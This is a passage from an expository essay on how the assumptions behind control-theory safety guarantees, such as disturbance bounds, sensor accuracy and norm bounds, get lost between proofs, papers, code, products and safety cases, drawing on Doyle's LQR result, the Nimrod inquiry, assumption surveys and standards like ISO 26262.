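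They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller they call provably correct. In simulation, it completed the manoeuvre despite the same failure, and they conclude that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The design assumes linearised equations around a set of flight conditions, known actuator limits, and uncertainty in the form of lost control effectiveness, which is exactly the form of the simulated failure. One successful simulation of a failure the proof covers is weak evidence about 200 real flights, or about a disoriented pilot. The abstract of their 2010 article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, is more careful. In it, they write that the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash, and they name the new controller after its features instead of its proof.

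### Doyle's result on lost margins

A controller with fixed gains can also lose its robustness while its theorem remains correct. The best-known case involves the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). With the whole state measured and one command signal, an LQR loop stays stable as long as the actuator is more than half as strong as modeled, with no upper limit. Doyle showed in 1978 that this guarantee disappears once the controller has to estimate the state.

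Doyle's example has two state variables, and the sensor measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

The number m is the actuator's true strength, which is 1 in the model. The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the optimal estimator corrects both estimates by d times the difference between measurement and prediction. The gain f depends on how heavily the cost function penalises the state, and the gain d depends on how strong the disturbance w is compared with the sensor noise.

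If the controller could measure both states, the loop would be stable whenever m·f > 2. With f = 10, any actuator with more than a fifth of its nominal strength would do. With the estimator, one necessary condition for stability is

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, so m < 1 + 1/(d·f).

For d = f = 10, the system stays stable only if the actuator is less than 1% stronger or about 7% weaker than modeled. For d = f = 100, the upper margin shrinks to 0.01%. The designer can make this margin arbitrarily small by penalizing the state more heavily and assuming a better sensor, yet each of these controllers is optimal for the model.

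Doyle's result means that optimality is no evidence of robustness, so the engineer has to check the margin separately. For a linear plant with a known model, this is a short calculation, as it was here. Not every such controller is fragile, since the same plant has wider margins with a milder cost function.

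## How assumptions drop out of papers and safety arguments

The adaptive control proofs of around 1980 stated that the designer must know an upper bound on the plant's order, so critics knew what to attack. An assumption is harder to question when the text leaves it out, and many people who rely on a controller never see its proof. They read an abstract, download the code, buy a product that contains the controller, or approve a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

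An assumption can go missing even when the mathematics is correct, as in Plant B. Its disturbance bound of 0.5 has to cover model and sensor errors as well as gusts. With a model error and a sensor error of 0.1 each, only 0.3 is left for gusts, so a data sheet stating that the controller withstands gusts of up to 0.5 would be wrong.

### What papers state

The survey by Li and colleagues counts the assumptions stated explicitly in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance (monitors and fallbacks). They left out papers without an obvious guarantee and papers that closely resembled others in the collection. In the papers they kept, they marked every guarantee and every condition attached to it, looking for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They rewrote each condition as a statement that could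 turn out false and gave it one or more of 14 tags.

This produced 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Because one assumption can have several tags, the shares below refer to 637 tags.

| Category | Share of tags | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | Structure of the model, its accuracy, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, simulators and other tools taken as correct |
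| Physical | 18.7% | Real-world physics, starting states, actuator limits, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensors and learned perception |

The last row amounts to about 54 tags. Safety is the most common guarantee, yet assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of its conditions than of the conditions for feasibility or performance. One would expect a larger share for safety, because a robot that overlooks an obstacle can hit it however good its controller is.

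Neural networks have two tags of their own, one for architecture and one for regularity, such as a limit on how steeply the output changes. Together these make up 4.0% of all tags, or about 25, compared with 35.5% for model structure and 14.3% for model accuracy. Most papers that use a network treat it like any other smooth function and give no specifics about it.

The survey also includes a paper with an explicit sensing assumption, which proves safety if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. With k = 2 and m = 10, for example, a simple counter could check this while the plant runs.

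Brunke and colleagues describe a similar gap in their review of safe learning in robotics. Most of the methods they cover assume that the controller can measure the state, perhaps with some noise, and neglect state estimation. They list verifying assumptions as an open challenge, because engineers can hardly confirm a Lipschitz constant or a disturbance bound before the robot operates. They add that implementing a method introduces further approximations, such as linearising a model. They ask for systematic ways to verify assumptions, or at least to measure how much they matter, with as little data as possible.

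The survey's counts have limits. If a paper never mentions sensor noise, its method may need perfect measurements, or its model may already include the noise. Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted assumptions about sensing and neural networks under their broad tag for model structure, and that page limits may explain some omissions. They double-coded only 10% to 20% of the material. Above all, they counted statements in papers and did not test whether any assumption holds on a real plant or whether readers forget it.

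### From the theorem to the abstract and the code

The method in the paper by Brogat-Motte and colleagues, discussed earlier, needs known norm bounds, but the abstract does not mention them. Someone who reads only the abstract therefore has no reason to ask where such bounds would come from. Nobody has reported that this omission misled an engineer.

Programmers who implemented SafeOpt dropped one of the paper's assumptions when they replaced the factor β from the theorem with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that programmers had no convenient way to follow the theorem, because the original formula for β contained large numerical constants and an improved one was difficult to evaluate.

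Replacing the proved β with a constant also hides the condition. The proved β depends on the norm bound B, so the user has to supply B to a program that computes it. If the program uses a constant instead, the user may never learn that the safety theorem needs such a bound.

Specialists still know about the bound. Tokmak and colleagues state in their discussion of related work that SafeOpt and its extensions need it to prove safety. In this case, the assumption remained in the literature but not in the software, so an engineer had to read the papers to learn about it.

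### From the code to the product

No published account seems to trace an assumption about a learned controller from a software library into a product and show that it was dropped there, so the following discussion of this step is inference.

Often one firm builds the machine and another writes its control software. Suppose the manufacturer of plant B switches to a cheaper sensor, whose error is 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the model error stays the same, the largest tolerable gust falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The software hasn't changed, so its tests still pass. The manufacturer would notice the problem only if someone had recorded how large the sensor error may be and why.

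An assumption can weaken further during operation. Plant B's disturbance can exceed its bound without harm while the state is far enough from the limit. If a monitor logs dozens of these violations without an accident, its operators may come to regard them as normal. Diane Vaughan described this process in the space shuttle programme and called it the normalisation of deviance. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, summarise her point that once a warning has become part of routine operations, further warnings of the same kind no longer stand out.

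### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers", Haddon-Cave wrote in the inquiry's report, the Nimrod Review. He blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes these passages from the report.

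This is another form of the argument from clean test runs, and it has the same weakness, because an old aircraft is not in the same condition as a new one. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the neglect of ageing among the shortcomings of military safety cases, along with missing input from operators, routine outsourcing and "prior assumptions of safety".

Interpretations differ on how much the safety case itself contributed to the accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* states that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor, but Haddon-Cave himself criticised how people used the method more than the method itself. He traced the deeper causes to organisation and management, and he recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" instead of abolishing them. According to *Developing Compelling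 Safety Cases* (2025), he wanted to emphasise that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

The Nimrod case is relevant because a large, expensive effort left its most important assumption unexamined. The case involved neither a learned controller nor a theorem.

### Activities that cannot reveal a problem

Rae and Alexander call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. The result is false assurance, which they define as unjustified confidence that safety goals have been met. Their definition of probative blindness has three parts: someone carries out a specific activity, people intend or believe that it provides new information about safety, and nobody's beliefs about safety change as a result. It excludes training campaigns and posters, which nobody expects to reveal anything, and checks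 that nobody carried out.

It is useful to ask whether work on a proof could have revealed a danger. The invariance proof for plant B assumes that |w| ≤ 0.5, so the proof is the same whether real gusts reach 0.3 or 0.7. Checking it by computer can expose errors in the algebra but not gusts above 0.5, which measurement can detect. A team that spends months on a verified proof without measuring the gusts may become more confident in the guarantee without learning more about the disturbance that could break it.

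Rae and Alexander also note that trying to prove a design safe may uncover ambiguous requirements or bugs, which is useful even if the proof's assumptions remain unchecked.

They chose four major accidents as evidence because, according to existing accounts, beliefs about safety played a significant role in the events leading up to them. Accidents selected this way can illustrate probative blindness, but they cannot show how common it is among projects that had no accident.

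### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias among the problems that Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, has identified. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe may look for reasons why it is and neglect reasons why it isn't. A 2014 mailing-list message reports that she was also concerned that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its writers' mindset instead of challenging them.

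The abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) makes a broader claim, that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about AI models rather than controllers, similarly calls building a safety case an example of motivated reasoning.

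Not everyone agrees that safety cases are worse than other methods. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the regulator don't suffer from it too. Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in safety-case proceedings and in civil aviation, which certifies aircraft differently. According to the message, assessors show no systematic bias in how they treat these arguments.

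These are opinions based on experience, as is much of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, but they point out that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they work. To settle the dispute, researchers could give the same flawed design to two groups of engineers, ask one to argue that it is safe and the other to find its faults, and count the faults each group reports.

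Outside reviewers are a good defence against the bias, according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), but they usually take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. *Assurance 2.0* therefore proposes that the writers of a safety case search systematically for objections, which it calls defeaters, and document each one with its answer. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe.

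For plant B, a list of defeaters might contain four entries: a gust may exceed 0.3, the sensor may degrade, the actuator may deliver less than the full command, and the state may start outside the limits. Suppose the engineer has answered the last two by testing the actuator and adding a check at start-up. Under one published scoring method, the score would be 2|4, meaning that two of four objections have been answered. The list is more informative than the score, because the engineer could raise the score to 12|14 by adding and answering ten trivial objections, which would leave the gusts as uncertain as before.

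Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with experience of real safety cases and similar arguments. The interviewees mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. They had reservations about methods that calculate confidence as a number, and mentioned extra work, poor guidance and doubts about trustworthiness as barriers to using formal assessment methods. The researchers recruited the interviewees from their own professional networks, so the answers may not be typical.

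The reservations about numbers seem justified. Diemert and colleagues report that when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of such calculations, they mostly failed or got implausible results. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* adds that proponents usually support a technique with one plausible example instead of a controlled experiment.

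### How people read formal statements

Even if an assumption survives every step, someone still has to understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can judge a formal specification. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a language for requirements that refer to time. On plant B, for example,

G₍₀,₁₀₎(|x| ≤ 1)

would mean that the deviation stays within 1 at all times from 0 to 10.

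The 62 participants each judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. Each case showed robots on a grid playing capture the flag, together with a specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. For example, a specification that required the robots to reach the flag without requiring them to bring it home would permit a losing plan.

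On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have got about 50% right. Participants usually recognised valid specifications but also tended to accept those that permitted a loss. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Across all participants, confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

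This result is worrying for anyone reading a guarantee, because the reader's main task is to find the situations it does not cover. Siu and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real-world things. Reading w as "gusts" would be a mistake of this kind.

The experiment still differs from real use of learned controllers. Only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and the task was a game with pictures of a small grid, in which nobody had to decide whether to run a machine.

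No one seems to have done an experiment on whether engineers test a learned controller less, or run the plant closer to its limits, when the same controller comes with a proof. The concern that a proof makes people careless therefore rests on indirect evidence from accidents in other fields, general research on bias, and related experiments.

Researchers who write formal specifications have rarely tested whether people can interpret them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable by people. None of the papers included a test in which people other than its authors interpreted the specifications it produced.

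### What standards ask for

According to Diemert and colleagues, standards or regulations require safety cases or similar arguments in the car, rail, nuclear, defence, and oil and gas industries. Hobbs mentions two such standards, EN 50129 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars. A required safety case can still omit a theorem's assumptions, because its writer may cite the theorem without stating them.

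The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has a more specific rule for a component developed before anyone knows which vehicle will use it, called a safety element out of context. The supplier may develop such a component but has to write down assumptions about the vehicle and the component's use in it. Once the component is part of a particular vehicle, somebody has to confirm that these assumptions hold. For plant B's controller, one assumption could be "sensor error at most 0.1". The manufacturer with the cheaper sensor would then discover the conflict before the product reached a customer.

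The rule works well for assumptions that somebody can check. But if the supplier writes "the norm of the unknown function is at most 10", the carmaker has no test that could confirm it. The rule also does not uncover assumptions that nobody wrote down.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers situations the design can't handle even when everything works as designed, such as fog blocking a camera's view. Its 2022 edition also calls for manufacturers to monitor for such situations after release. This monitoring is the right way to check assumptions about a vehicle's surroundings, because many of them can fail only in operation.

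The European Union adopted a machinery regulation in 2023 and planned to apply it from January 2027. As adopted, it requires the manufacturer to determine a machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. A control system whose behaviour evolves as it learns must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.

A movement space is a constraint on the machine's behaviour, like |x| ≤ 1, and a safety filter is one way to enforce it. The rule sets the limit, but an engineer who relies on a filter still has to justify the disturbance bound that the filter assumes.

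Standards can also accept evidence other than proof. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* describes how IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, lets developers reuse software in a new application based on its record in earlier use. The author calls the requirements weak. Such evidence suits heuristics, which have a record of use instead of a theorem, but its value depends on how closely the new conditions resemble the old ones.

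### Proposals for keeping assumptions visible

Li and colleagues conclude their survey with four recommendations for people who publish guarantees. The right-hand column applies them to plant B.

| Recommendation | Example for plant B |
|---|---|
| State whether the guarantee depends on the starting state, and describe the permitted set | The state must start between −1 and 1. From 1.1, a constant disturbance of 0.5 makes it grow without limit |
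| State what the sensors and perception must achieve, and show how the result changes with their quality | A sensor error of s leaves 0.5 − s for everything else |
| Give numbers for neural networks, such as slope bounds, calibration errors or operating limits | A network that differs from u = −x by at most 0.1 leaves 0.4 |
| Separate the randomness in the data from the randomness in operation | Report one risk for misleading data and another for unlucky runs |

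For the last recommendation they propose a standard form:

Pr_data[ Pr_run[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the data are good enough with probability at least 95%, and if they are, at least 99% of runs succeed.

The recommendations are easy to follow, and the sensitivity analyses would help an engineer who changes a component. The recommendations improve the reporting of assumptions but do not make any of them easier to confirm. Fiedler and colleagues go further in their full paper on SafeOpt, arguing that a safety guarantee should use only assumptions that practitioners judge to be reliable and reasonable.

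A computer can sometimes derive the assumption. In a case study on autonomous aircraft, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a system without its neural network for perception and calculates the weakest condition on the network's outputs that still ensures safety. Engineers can use this condition as a specification when training and testing the network, and as a monitor during operation.

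The idea is easy to try on plant B. If the controller applies the negative of the sensor reading, within the actuator's limits, and other disturbances reach up to 0.5, the weakest condition on the reading depends on the true state:

| True state | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that keep the plant safe | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.4 or more | 1 or more |

In the middle of the range, the sensor may be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, but at the upper limit it may only read too high, never too low. Requiring accuracy to 0.1 everywhere would be stricter than necessary in the middle and too lax at the upper limit, where a reading of 0.9 could let the next state reach 1.1. These sensor requirements are calculated from plant B's equation and the bound of 0.5, so they are only as reliable as those two assumptions.
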